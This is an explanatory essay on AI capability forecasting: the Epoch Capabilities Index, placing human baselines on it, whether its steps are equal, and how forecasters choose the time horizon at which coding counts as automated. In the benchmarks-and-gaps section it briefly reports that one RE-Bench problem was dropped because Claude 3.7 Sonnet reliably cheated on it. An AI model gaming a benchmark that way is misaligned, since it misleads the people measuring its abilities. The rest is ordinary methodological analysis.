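The AI Futures Project's forecasting model is still based on effective compute, but since August 2026 the project has displayed progress in ECI points by default. One reason is that two systems have equal effective compute if they are equally capable, so defining effective compute requires a capability metric. The project also doubts that a single figure for training compute still determines capability. For example, if a developer trains a new system partly on another system's output, it is unclear how much of the other system's compute should count towards the new one.

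The project assumes that ECI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, and fixes the line with two current values. In August 2026 the best score was 161, and it was rising by 15 points a year. If E is effective compute, E₀ its level in August 2026 and g the yearly growth of its natural logarithm at that time, then

ECI = 161 + 15 × ln(E ÷ E₀) ÷ g

If effective compute was growing tenfold a year, each tenfold increase adds 15 points to the index. If AI-assisted research raised that growth to a hundredfold a year, the index would gain 30 points a year.

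Ho and colleagues found some evidence that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. To separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained by the same recipe. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of ability, or 9 to 11 ECI points. Better algorithms added about 0.3 units a year among the best systems, equivalent to cutting the compute needed for the same ability sixfold each year. This estimate is very uncertain, because results from the three families ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold one.

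The number of index points that a given increase in compute adds is uncertain for the same reason. Dividing the overall growth in ability by the average effect of compute implies that effective compute grew about 26-fold a year. Estimates from separate model families range from 16-fold to almost 100-fold, and the Astral Codex Ten retrospective put the figure at 10.7-fold. This uncertainty hardly matters while growth continues at its present rate, because the AI Futures Project sets the line by that rate. But it does matter for estimating the effect of a chip shortage. Training with a tenth of the compute would lower a company's score by about 15 points if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or by about 10 points on the Llama average. At the August pace, those losses are equivalent to delays of twelve and eight months.

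The line may not stay straight either. Ho and colleagues point out that a new algorithm may save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If so, the points gained from each tenfold increase would change as systems grow.

### Placing people and milestones on the scale

Forecasters also need to know which score a milestone requires. In the discussion of the launch announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI's staff wrote that no score had been matched to AGI and that the index (ECI) had no human baseline. Epoch still describes absolute scores as meaningless by themselves, and its current description of the index includes neither an AGI score nor a human baseline. Epoch does provide a curve for each benchmark, showing the score to expect from a system with a given ECI. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity,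 which can differ from the general score by several points.

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, has since added human baselines to Ho and colleagues' model. It enters groups of people as if they were AI systems, using human scores already published for the benchmarks. The average person scored 0.55, a skilled generalist 1.54, a domain expert with PhD-level training 2.54 (the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro), a committee of experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5 scored 2.81 on this version of the scale, which differs slightly from the original because it sets its zero with a different benchmark. The paper projects that AI systems will pass top performers in October 2027 if the trend continues.

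These placements rest on very few scores, usually two to four for each group. The table of human results lists only two for top performers. One comes from the best player on GeoBench, a geography benchmark, and the other from a triple gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solving a set of competition problems. The interval around the 2027 date, May 2027 to March 2028, does not include the uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale.

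The order of the groups also depended on removing eight benchmarks that people find easy but AI systems have found hard. When the lab kept them in, the average person scored higher than the domain expert. Published studies had mostly tested ordinary people on common-sense puzzles and experts on difficult science questions. Because AI systems struggled with the puzzles, the model rated them as difficult, which raised the scores of people who solved them. The lab's later *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) places nine human groups on a scale with Epoch's units. However, it calls a single axis for people and AI "arguably quite objectionable" and uses four axes instead.

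Even a well-measured human baseline would not be a threshold for AGI. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the domain experts on this scale in 2025, yet employers still needed experts. The lab warns that benchmarks leave out the ambiguity, judgment and prolonged effort of real work. The AI Futures Project bases its thresholds on metrics other than human scores. It uses metrics such as coding uplift to place the Automated Coder, and then reads off the ECI at that point.

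### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Epoch describes the ECI scale as linear: in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis, whose doubts about METR's chart also apply here, argues that the data can't establish this. The scores rank AI systems, but the distances between scores depend on the curve assumed to link capability to benchmark results. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 90% on a benchmark is a gain of 2.2 units, and going from 90% to 99% is a slightly larger gain of 2.4. The normal curve, a common alternative that looks almost the same, makes the second gain nearly a fifth smaller than the first.

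Ho and colleagues' model also assumes that the curve relating ability to score has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, someone could stretch one part of the ability scale and compress another, adjust the curves to match, and predict the same scores. The scores would then determine only the order of the systems. Intelligence tests have the same problem. Their designers scale the scores to follow a bell curve, so the gap between IQs of 100 and 115 equals the gap between 130 and 145 by convention.

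Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture, and is more worried about how benchmarks are designed. A benchmark is useful only if current systems get some of it right but not all, so its designers build it around what those systems can almost do. From 2024 onwards, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began to release systems trained to reason at length. Lewis found that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. If the tests shifted towards the new systems' strengths, the index would overstate how fast general ability rose. METR's suite also moves from one kind of task to another as tasks get longer, so a shift in what is tested could explain the apparent acceleration since 2024 in both measures. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

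The main defence of a composite index is its breadth, since a company that trains a system to excel at one benchmark raises only one of many scores. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may publish their best results, and tries to limit the effect by running some benchmarks itself and collecting other results from independent leaderboards. Breadth also seems to improve prediction. The index did not include METR's tasks at launch, yet it predicted results on them better than most single benchmarks did. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions from the statistical model behind the index had an average R² of 0.81.

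Averaging many benchmarks helps when one test is flawed or one company has trained for it. It is less effective against Lewis's main concern, because it does not remove a bias that most of the benchmarks share. Ho and colleagues say their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures for this reason, but says the speed-up it finds may not extend to work that is harder to check than programming and mathematics.

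Several uses of the index need only the order of the systems, such as saying which system is stronger overall or measuring how far one group of developers trails another in time. Mantell and Stewart report that on cybersecurity, the best system with freely downloadable weights scores about the same as the best closed systems did six or seven months earlier. That lag would stay the same if parts of the scale were stretched, because it depends only on when closed systems first reached the score. Conversions into other metrics don't require equal steps either. If five points have corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, a forecaster can use that relation whatever a point means, as long as it continues to hold.

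Claims about the speed of progress are more open to error. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI) summarizes a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's ECI scores had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Whether ability also grew twice as fast depends on a point near 160 representing the same gain in ability as a point near 140. Detecting a change of pace is difficult even when the model is right. When Ho and colleagues generated artificial data with steady progress, their method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average.

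Forecasting a crossing date doesn't require a scale with equal steps, but it does require choosing a curve. Stretching the upper part of the ECI scale would move the trend and the threshold together, so they would still meet on the same day. But a straight trend would then bend upwards, and a forecaster who fitted a straight line to the stretched scores would get a different date. ECI's steady rise and the exponential growth of the time horizon are largely the same progress shown on two scales that differ in this way. Both curves fit the past data, so a forecaster has to decide which will keep its shape beyond the last measured system.

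## Choosing the time horizon at which coding counts as automated

No AI system has yet taken over all the coding at an AI company, so forecasters have to estimate the time horizon such a system would have. Since April 2025, the AI Futures Project and its collaborators have published central estimates ranging from six weeks to 125 years of working time, a thousandfold range (they count 40 hours to a working week and 2,000 to a working year). Even six weeks, or 240 hours, is far above the 16 hours beyond which METR called measurements from its earlier task suite unreliable.

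### Two estimates for a superhuman coder

Time-horizon extension, the simpler of the two forecasting methods published with *AI 2027*, continues METR's trend until it reaches the 80% horizon that a superhuman coder (SC) would need. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing that horizon. They assumed a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), so the central estimate is the geometric mean of the two ends. Jurkovic's range was 16 to 4,000 hours, which gives a central estimate of √(16 × 4,000), or about 250 hours.

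| Estimate | Low end | Central | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, on METR's tasks | 16 hours | 1.5 months | 2 years |
| Lifland, on real work | 1 week | 6 months | 12 years |
| Lifland, on METR's tasks | 1 month | 10 years | 1,200 years |

Lifland first considered time horizons on real work, measured by how long tasks take the best people when they have strong incentives. He reasoned that an AI system that could fairly consistently do tasks that take these people six months should be able to automate large coding projects. He thought a horizon of less than a week was highly unlikely to be enough.

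He then converted this figure to METR's scale. Even with longer tasks added, METR's suite would leave out some difficulties of real work, and Lifland guessed that the most important was poor feedback. METR's human times are also longer than a top engineer's would be, because the people METR hired were competent but not the very best, were not always specialists, and did not know the code. However, some of METR's tasks have unrealistically strict scoring, which lowers the converted figure. Lifland settled on ten years, which is twenty times his figure for real work. The 1,200 years at the top of the range is 12 years of real work multiplied by a hundred to allow for the ways in which METR's tasks and timings may differ from a company's, not the length of a project that any company would need.

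Jurkovic started from how people perform on METR's tasks. People, like AI systems, fail more often as tasks get longer, and when scored the same way they have a horizon of only about 90 minutes. An AI with that horizon might already beat people at many coding tasks. Jurkovic took ten years as a sensible upper bound on the horizon needed, and expected that an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues. An SC must do more than that, because it must handle any coding task the company's best engineer can. The 90-minute figure is also a weak guide, since METR's contractors often gave up for reasons such as boredom or the pay scheme. AI systems passed 90 minutes in 2025 without replacing the engineers at AI companies.

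Lifland and Jurkovic both required 80% reliability, though they first considered a lower figure. METR calculates task lengths only from successful attempts, which tend to be quicker, and the two forecasters counted an AI as successful only if it was at least as fast and cheap as a person. By that standard, an AI with the same mix of strengths as the best engineers would need a success rate somewhat below 50%. But current systems have much more uneven abilities. A system that succeeds 40% of the time on a human budget might reach only 45–50% with ten times as long, so systems like those of 2025 might need a success rate over 90%. The forecasters expected an SC to be better rounded and chose 80%, partly because METR already reported horizons at that level.

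They left out uncertainty about the reliability figure, reasoning that a forecaster could express the same adjustment as a longer or shorter horizon. The required horizon therefore combines judgments about how long real tasks are, how reliably an AI must do them, and how METR's tasks differ from a company's. The two forecasters added four months separately for the SC's speed and cost, which the horizon does not cover.

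### Adding up the gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, separates some of these judgments. It starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. They used five of the seven problems, dropping one that AI systems could solve by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. They counted the benchmark as saturated at an average score of 1.5, better than about 95% of human attempts. The best system at the time scored about 0.6, and a logistic curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

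Next they listed what a system with that score would still lack. They arranged the gaps as a series of milestones, each including everything the previous one required, so that the times could be added. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch also gave estimates. The table shows the medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
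| Longer tasks (time horizon) | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Thirtyfold speed and numbers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The simulation gave median dates of 2028, 2027 and 2032, respectively. These dates do not follow directly from the sums, because the distributions are skewed and the simulation lets AI speed up research along the way.

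For the first row, Lifland used an 80% horizon of roughly two to four weeks, much lower than the ten years he used in the other method. Separate rows now covered much of what the ten-year threshold had allowed for. He expected the horizon to reach about six months by the time a system had closed the remaining gaps. He gave this method significantly more weight because he preferred to model the gaps directly rather than raise the required horizon to cover them.

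The individual rows still depend on guesswork. To estimate the delay from working without feedback, Lifland first guessed that taking away the automatic scoring in RE-Bench would set AI systems back 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work can be much harder to check than RE-Bench without its scores, and then by 10–50%, because a system that had come this far would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, which gave 0.8 to 45 months.

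Jurkovic had some data on the same gap. On METR's messier tasks of less than an hour, the best system of early 2025 did about as well as a system from November 2023 did on tidier ones, a lag of 15 months. On longer tasks the lag was seven months. Jurkovic nevertheless gave a median of only three months, expecting that a system able to finish very long projects would already have closed much of the gap. The FutureSearch forecasters, who doubted that AI would soon learn to plan well without easily obtained feedback, gave 18 months.

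### From a horizon to effective compute

In its new model, published in December 2025, the AI Futures Project returned to a single required time horizon, this time for the Automated Coder (AC), and called the choice a guess. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the required horizon at 80% reliability was 3 years, and Lifland's was 125 years.

The model converts this horizon into effective compute. It estimates how effective compute grew over the years covered by METR's trend, then extrapolates the relation between horizon and effective compute to the required horizon. For example, if the horizon doubled every four months while effective compute grew tenfold a year, each doubling would take a little over twice as much effective compute. Lifland's threshold is more than five doublings above Kokotajlo's, so it would require about 60 times as much.

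The result also affects the forecast for the years before the AC arrives. The model uses an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The AI Futures Project fixes one point on the curve with an estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding, and makes the curve reach 100% at the level required for an AC. A higher threshold therefore stretches the curve, so AI takes over coding more gradually and contributes less to research in the meantime. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the announcement, one of the model's developers explained that the model uses the horizon only to set this required level of compute. Another method, such as a comparison with the brain, could supply the figure instead.

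Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the time horizon required for an AC from 3 years to 1 year, about 1.6 doublings, citing how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year.

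One AI system can be evidence for both changes. Its measured horizon shows how far AI has moved along the scale. To learn where the threshold lies, a forecaster also needs to know how much of an engineer's job a system with that horizon can do. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour. If it was already doing a large part of engineers' work, full automation may need a shorter horizon than Kokotajlo had thought. The update describes a surge in the usefulness of coding agents and mentions that, nine months after its release, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. But Kokotajlo showed no calculation leading from such evidence to a threshold of one year rather than six months or two years. His old and new thresholds were also both more than a thousand times longer than the horizon he was judging from.

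### Weeks or decades

Kokotajlo described the difficulty in December: "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?" The two horizons are about ten doublings apart.

One argument for a short horizon is that programmers seldom do anything that takes much longer. Lifland and Jurkovic thought a month about right for the easier end of difficult coding projects, and six months for very difficult ones. If few tasks at an AI company last longer than that, the ability to do ten-year tasks adds little. (Forecasters can also calculate a threshold from data on the length of tasks in real jobs.)

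Companies usually split a project that takes years into parts that engineers finish in days or weeks, so an AI system would only have to manage the longest part that nobody can split further. METR's definition of length fits this argument, since it counts work that people could do in parallel as many short tasks. However, someone has to divide the project, notice when the plan is failing and make the parts work together. A company with an AC would have no human engineers left to do this, so the AI would need those skills too.

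Thomas Kwa of METR, commenting on the December model, called both 3 years and 125 years "complete overkill". Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years. But Kwa was asking when AI would do enough of the coding for experiments and research taste to become the main limits on progress, which could happen while engineers were still doing important work. An AC has to be worth more to the company than all those engineers. Some of the disagreement over the number may therefore come from using different milestones.

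The case for a long horizon rests largely on what METR's tasks leave out, such as large codebases. METR's eight-hour tasks typically involve files with about 500 lines of code in total. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the amount of code grows in proportion to task length, reaching about 20,000 lines for a one-month task, but their milestone for large codebases involved more than 500,000. That is 25 times as much code, so by the same rule it would correspond to a horizon of about two years. Lifland thought the number of lines an engineer changes matters more than the size of the files, and he treated the step as equivalent to a fourfold increase rather than a 25-fold one.

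Engineers also have unwritten knowledge of their company's systems that newcomers take months to learn. One participant in the forum discussion defended the long thresholds as a way to allow for this knowledge. It gave METR's maintainers a large advantage over contractors, but Lifland expected such an advantage to shrink on longer tasks, because a newcomer with six months to finish a project has time to learn the code.

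Real assignments also tend to be vaguer than METR's tasks. The FutureSearch forecasters imagined an AI having to satisfy dozens of people whose wishes conflict and change, with no score to measure its performance. Lifland had repeatedly seen AI improve faster than he expected on easily checked benchmarks but affect real work less than he would have predicted from the scores.

These arguments can all be right, because those for a short horizon are mostly about how long real tasks are, while those for a long one are mostly about how much real work an hour on METR's suite represents. Lifland accepted some of each, and so arrived at six months of real work and ten years on METR's tasks. But lengthening the horizon is a poor way to account for a missing skill. An AI that cannot work without ready-made tests may still need them after its horizon on well-specified tasks has doubled several more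 times. Or its developers may, within a few months, train it to work without them, which would make the long threshold unnecessary.

### Whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder

The meaning of very long horizons is also unclear. Kwa asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the job with less feedback. METR's suite can't test this because none of its tasks involve working back and forth with a person. In a February 2026 note, Kwa built a forecasting model for METR that does not use time horizons. In that model, AI approaches full automation of research but never reaches it, so there is no final threshold to choose.

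By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had similar doubts. Lifland and colleagues wrote that a major weakness of their original approach was not knowing which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. The answer depends partly on what a horizon means. On Kokotajlo's preferred reading, a company should use the AI for coding tasks much shorter than its horizon and hire a person for much longer ones. If an AI is better than people at tasks of every length, the company should never switch to a person, so the horizon is infinite. METR's definition uses the AI's own success rate instead of a comparison with people. As Lifland and Jurkovic had noted in 2025, the horizon on that definition stays finite as long as success keeps falling with task length, as it does for people. An AI with an infinite horizon on Kokotajlo's reading could therefore have a horizon of a few years on METR's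 definition.

Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, that people "disagree wildly" about the capability an automated coder needs. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that this would hardly matter if horizons were about to shoot up towards infinity, and Lifland agreed that it depends on how sharply growth accelerates. On a steady trend it matters a great deal, and a forecaster can then get almost any date by choosing the threshold. Turning the usual calculation around shows how:

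threshold = current horizon × 2^(time until the milestone ÷ doubling time)

If the current 80% horizon is one hour and doubles every four months, a forecaster who expects automated coding in two years needs a threshold of 64 hours. Four years requires about 4,100 hours, or two working years, and six years requires about 131 working years. The first threshold falls within Jurkovic's published range for an SC, and the other two fall within Lifland's. A forecaster who already has a date in mind can therefore find a defensible threshold to match it, perhaps without noticing that the threshold seems reasonable because of the date. Forecasters cannot use measurements to correct their choice of threshold until an AC exists.

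The threshold can also shift along with other assumptions. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he was unsure whether to keep the same threshold if he replaced superexponential growth with a steady exponential, because he would be interpreting horizons differently. Lifland's central threshold rose from 10 years for an SC to 125 years for an AC, although an AC is the easier milestone. The weight he gave to superexponential growth also rose, from 45% to about 90%. A higher threshold makes the forecast date later and faster growth makes it earlier, so large changes in both can leave the date much the same. This does not mean Lifland chose one to offset the other, but a reader who saw only the date could not tell that either had changed.

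In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose their parameters. They had tried not to look at the results first, though Lifland had seen the output of a simplified model before setting his values for coding uplift. Kokotajlo said that he had guessed each value without working out what date it implied. These precautions make deliberate tuning less likely, but evidence about which horizon an AC would have is still missing. The project now relies more on coding uplift, mainly because its forecasters are much less uncertain about which uplift corresponds to an AC than about which horizon does.

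## Deriving a threshold from the lengths of tasks in real jobs

A forecaster can also try to calculate the required time horizon from data on real work instead of judging it directly. The forecaster first finds out how long the tasks in an occupation take, then chooses the share of the work that AI must be able to do before the occupation counts as automated. The threshold is the task length below which that share of the work falls. For example, if AI must be able to do 95% of an engineer's work, and 95% of that work is in tasks shorter than 60 hours, the threshold is a 60-hour horizon.

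Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same relation in the other direction, to turn a measured horizon into an automated share of AI research:

automated share = F(h)

Here h is the AI system's time horizon, and F(h) is the share of all working hours that people spend on tasks no longer than h. Solving for h gives the threshold for any chosen share. The formula assumes that the system can do every task up to length h and none that are longer, so it leaves out success rates between 0 and 100%.

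### Counting tasks and counting hours

A forecaster can measure the share in tasks or in hours, and the two give very different thresholds. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that task lengths in some job follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 2 hours and a standard deviation of 2 on the natural-log scale. About two thirds of the tasks then take between 16 minutes and 15 hours. The share of tasks shorter than T hours is

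share of tasks = Φ((ln T − ln 2) ÷ 2)

where Φ gives the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Take T = 27, the longest horizon METR estimated in November 2026. The difference between ln 27 and ln 2 is 2.60, half of that is 1.30, and Φ(1.30) is 0.90. An AI system with this horizon could do 90% of the tasks.

For the share of hours, each task has to count in proportion to its length. Weighting a lognormal distribution this way produces another one with the same spread, but multiplies the median by e raised to the square of the standard deviation. In this example the multiplier is e⁴, or about 55. Half of all working time therefore goes into tasks longer than 109 hours, although only about 2% of tasks are that long. The formula becomes

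share of hours = Φ((ln T − ln 2 − 4) ÷ 2)

For 27 hours, the top line is now −1.40. Half of that is −0.70, and Φ(−0.70) is 0.24, so the system that can do 90% of the tasks can do only 24% of the work.

The same formulas give the horizon needed to cover a chosen share of tasks or hours. On a bell curve, 99% of cases lie below 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so covering 99% of tasks requires a horizon of 2 × e^(2 × 2.33), or about 210 hours. That horizon would cover only 63% of the hours. Covering 90% of the hours requires about 1,400 hours, and covering 99% requires about 11,500, nearly six working years.

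| Horizon (illustrative job) | Share of tasks | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 76% | 10% |
| 27 hours | 90% | 24% |
| 40 hours | 93% | 31% |
| 167 hours | 98.7% | 58% |
| 210 hours | 99% | 63% |
| 2,000 hours | 99.97% | 93% |

Hours are the better measure for a milestone like the Automated Coder, because AI has to replace everything the engineers get done. A count of tasks measures something narrower, such as how many of the requests in a queue an engineer could hand over. In this example, switching from 90% of tasks to 90% of hours raises the threshold by almost six doublings, or about 21 months of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November.

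### From a workday to a workyear

Many forecasts set their thresholds at units of working time, such as a workday or a workyear, instead of deriving them from the distribution of task lengths. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026), a paper on whether companies will start writing software they now buy, extends METR's trend to a workday of 8 hours, a workweek of 40, a workmonth of 167 and a workyear of 2,000. It fits one line to leading systems released since 2023, whose 50% horizons doubled about every 129 days, and another to those released since 2019, whose horizons doubled more slowly.

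Leading systems had already passed the workday task length at 50% success. On the faster line, they reach a workweek in December 2026 and a workmonth in September 2027. On the slower line, they reach these lengths in November 2027 and November 2028. At 80% success, they reach a workmonth between September 2028 and August 2030 and a workyear between January 2030 and August 2032, depending on the line.

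Malo and colleagues put the earliest workmonth date at September 2027, with an interval of April 2027 to February 2028. The interval accounts for variation among the AI systems they included, but not for uncertainty about METR's tasks. Their data end with systems released in April 2026, but using METR's November figures gives the same month and would put the workyear at about October 2028. A line that Malo and colleagues fitted only to systems released before February 2025 underestimated all eight later leading systems, whose median horizon was 3.6 times the predicted one.

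These thresholds do not come from data about jobs. In the illustrative job, a one-workday threshold covers 10% of the hours and a one-workmonth threshold covers 58%, but the figures could be quite different in another job. Someone who works eight hours a day may spend months on one problem. METR rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would automate every job, partly because most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks. Malo and colleagues do not treat their dates as forecasts of when companies will replace the software they buy, because a product combines many tasks and has to keep working after release.

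### Measured task lengths

Tadepalli assembled three sets of task lengths. The first covers the 96 longer tasks in METR's suite that people have completed under timed conditions. The second comes from a 2025 METR study in which 16 experienced open-source developers recorded their time on 246 issues, such as bugs to fix, in their own projects. The third comes from GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, with times reported by the professionals who wrote them.

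| Tasks | Number | Median | Longest | Share of hours in tasks over 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's timed tasks | 96 | 0.4 hours | 18.5 hours | 37% |
| Open-source issues | 246 | 1.2 hours | 10 hours | 10% |
| GDPval | 1,320 | 4 hours | 605 hours | not published |

Long tasks account for most of the time in METR's suite. Only 15 of the 96 tasks take more than four hours, but they make up 74% of the hours. The open-source issues vary much less in length, with a log standard deviation of about 0.9, so a horizon of eight or nine hours would cover 90% of the time spent on them. Their lengths are similar partly because METR asked the developers to provide issues of at most two hours and to split longer ones. None of the three sets is a representative sample of the work an engineer does in a year.

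The longest tasks matter most for the threshold and are the hardest to find in the data. Tadepalli assumed that task lengths above four hours follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). METR's tasks gave k = 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon covers about 60% of the remaining hours. Extending this curve until 1% of the hours are left gives a threshold of roughly 107 hours.

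That figure is probably too low. It rests on the 15 timed tasks over four hours, and the sample leaves out most of METR's longest tasks, which have only estimated lengths. In an exact Pareto distribution, the k for hours is one less than the k for a count of tasks. Tadepalli's count of the same tasks gave 1.74, which implies 0.74 for hours rather than the fitted 1.31. Leaving out the longest tasks would produce this kind of mismatch, because they would add many hours but little to the count. With k at 0.74, the threshold for 99% of hours rises from 107 hours to more than 1,300.

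Company records include longer tasks. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) describes about 10,000 tasks that 22 developers at one software company logged between 2004 and 2014. The tasks took from under an hour to hundreds of hours, and a single developer did 86% of them. The company required its developers to account for seven hours every day, so the log covers nearly all their working time, including work that a benchmark designer would leave out. The data are public, so a forecaster could calculate F for this company directly.

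But company logs record how long tasks take people who know the code, while METR's scale uses the times of outsiders. On small problems, outsiders took at least five times as long as METR's maintainers. A five-hour entry in a company log might therefore correspond to 25 hours or more on METR's scale, although the gap should shrink on longer tasks. A threshold taken from company records without converting the hours would be too low.

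No such log exists for most occupations, so researchers start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates how workers in 876 occupations divide their time among nearly 18,000 tasks. O*NET's surveys record how often workers do each task, but not how long it takes. The researchers asked a language model which of two tasks takes longer to do once, ranked the tasks from its answers, and solved for lengths that fit the ranking and fill a seven-hour day. They also asked ten or eleven workers in each of five occupations to rank their tasks. The estimated order agreed with the workers' combined order about as well as a typical individual worker's did.

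Counting hours instead of tasks raised the share of work that language models could help with in some jobs and lowered it in others. Language models could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, mainly record-keeping and planning, but these take up only 16% of working time. For actuaries, the share rose from 37% of tasks to 89% of hours, because they spend most of their time on analysis. These estimates have a serious gap as a basis for a horizon threshold, though, because they assign each task a single typical length and so leave out the occasional instance that takes months.

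Language models can also estimate the length of individual pieces of work. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate how long the work in 100,000 conversations would have taken a professional without AI. The average was 1.4 hours, but people choose which tasks to bring to a chatbot, so this sample doesn't give the distribution of task lengths in a whole job. In a test on 1,000 software tasks with tracked times, Claude's estimates ranked the tasks almost as well as the developers' own estimates did. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of human estimates, though on only 34 samples.

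Claude overestimated the lengths of short tasks and underestimated those of long ones. This error matters more for a threshold because it makes the distribution look narrower than it is. In the illustrative job, reducing the log standard deviation from 2 to 1.5 would lower the horizon needed for 90% of the hours from about 1,400 hours to 130. Estimates that are good enough to rank tasks can still give a threshold that is off by a factor of ten.

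*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence against using any sharp cutoff. Experienced workers assessed AI output on 12,078 examples of O*NET tasks involving text, most of which take people between one and ten hours. The average success rate was 60%, and it fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task was ten times as long. On a curve like METR's with a slope of 0.8, the same increase in length would reduce success from 60% to about 19%. If success declines as slowly as it did in this study, no particular length separates the work AI can do from the work it can't.

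### Where one task ends and the next begins

A distribution of task lengths also depends on how people divide the work. At the company that Jones and Cullum studied, a large client request first entered the log as one placeholder task with a rough estimate. If the client wanted the work done, the developers usually cancelled the placeholder and replaced it with several smaller tasks. Sometimes the client told them to start right away, and the request stayed a single task. The same work could therefore appear as one 200-hour task or as twenty ten-hour tasks, depending on how much planning the client wanted.

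*The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) analysed 61,817 tasks from 45 software projects, several of which lasted for years. The teams divided each project into components and each component into phases such as design, coding, review and testing. Each phase became a task for one person, who often worked on it in short bursts. One task, for example, took 81 minutes on one day and 131 minutes on the next. These records suggest that even a multi-year project consists of many small tasks.

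Suppose a team spends a year on 100 five-hour tasks and one 2,000-hour project. If the project counts as a single task, a 27-hour horizon covers 99% of the tasks and 20% of the hours. If the manager's plan lists the project as 400 five-hour tasks, the same horizon covers all the tasks and hours, even though the work is the same.

METR's rule that only interdependent work counts as one long task rules out counting the whole project as one task if different people could build its components separately. It also rules out treating every log entry as a separate task, since the person who writes a component has to understand its design, and the person who tests it has to know what it should do. The right length is somewhere in between and depends on how closely the parts are connected, which time records do not show.

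Even a task with clear boundaries can depend on earlier work. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of an email reply, which takes a few minutes to write but may draw on a conversation the AI system never heard, or on what the sender wants from a job. The length of the email task doesn't include the time the sender spent learning these things.

### The work that remains

Even with an agreed distribution, a forecaster still has to decide which share is enough. On a Pareto curve some work always remains beyond the horizon, so no finite threshold gives 100%. The importance of the remainder depends on how much it holds up everything else. Tadepalli models research as a set of tasks that cannot fully replace one another. When AI takes over some of them, people move to the rest, and the rest limits total output. Even with unlimited AI labour, output can rise at most by a factor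 of

(1 − automated share)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is zero, so that research needs every task in fixed proportion, automating 24% of the hours raises output by at most 32%, and automating 90% raises it at most tenfold. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limits are about twofold and 370-fold. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so the same automated share could mean very different things for the speed of progress.

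The Automated Coder milestone needs a stricter standard than a large increase in output. A company that has lost all its engineers has nobody to reassign to the remaining 10% of the work, so AI would have to do nearly all the work that is essential to coding, even the parts that take few hours.

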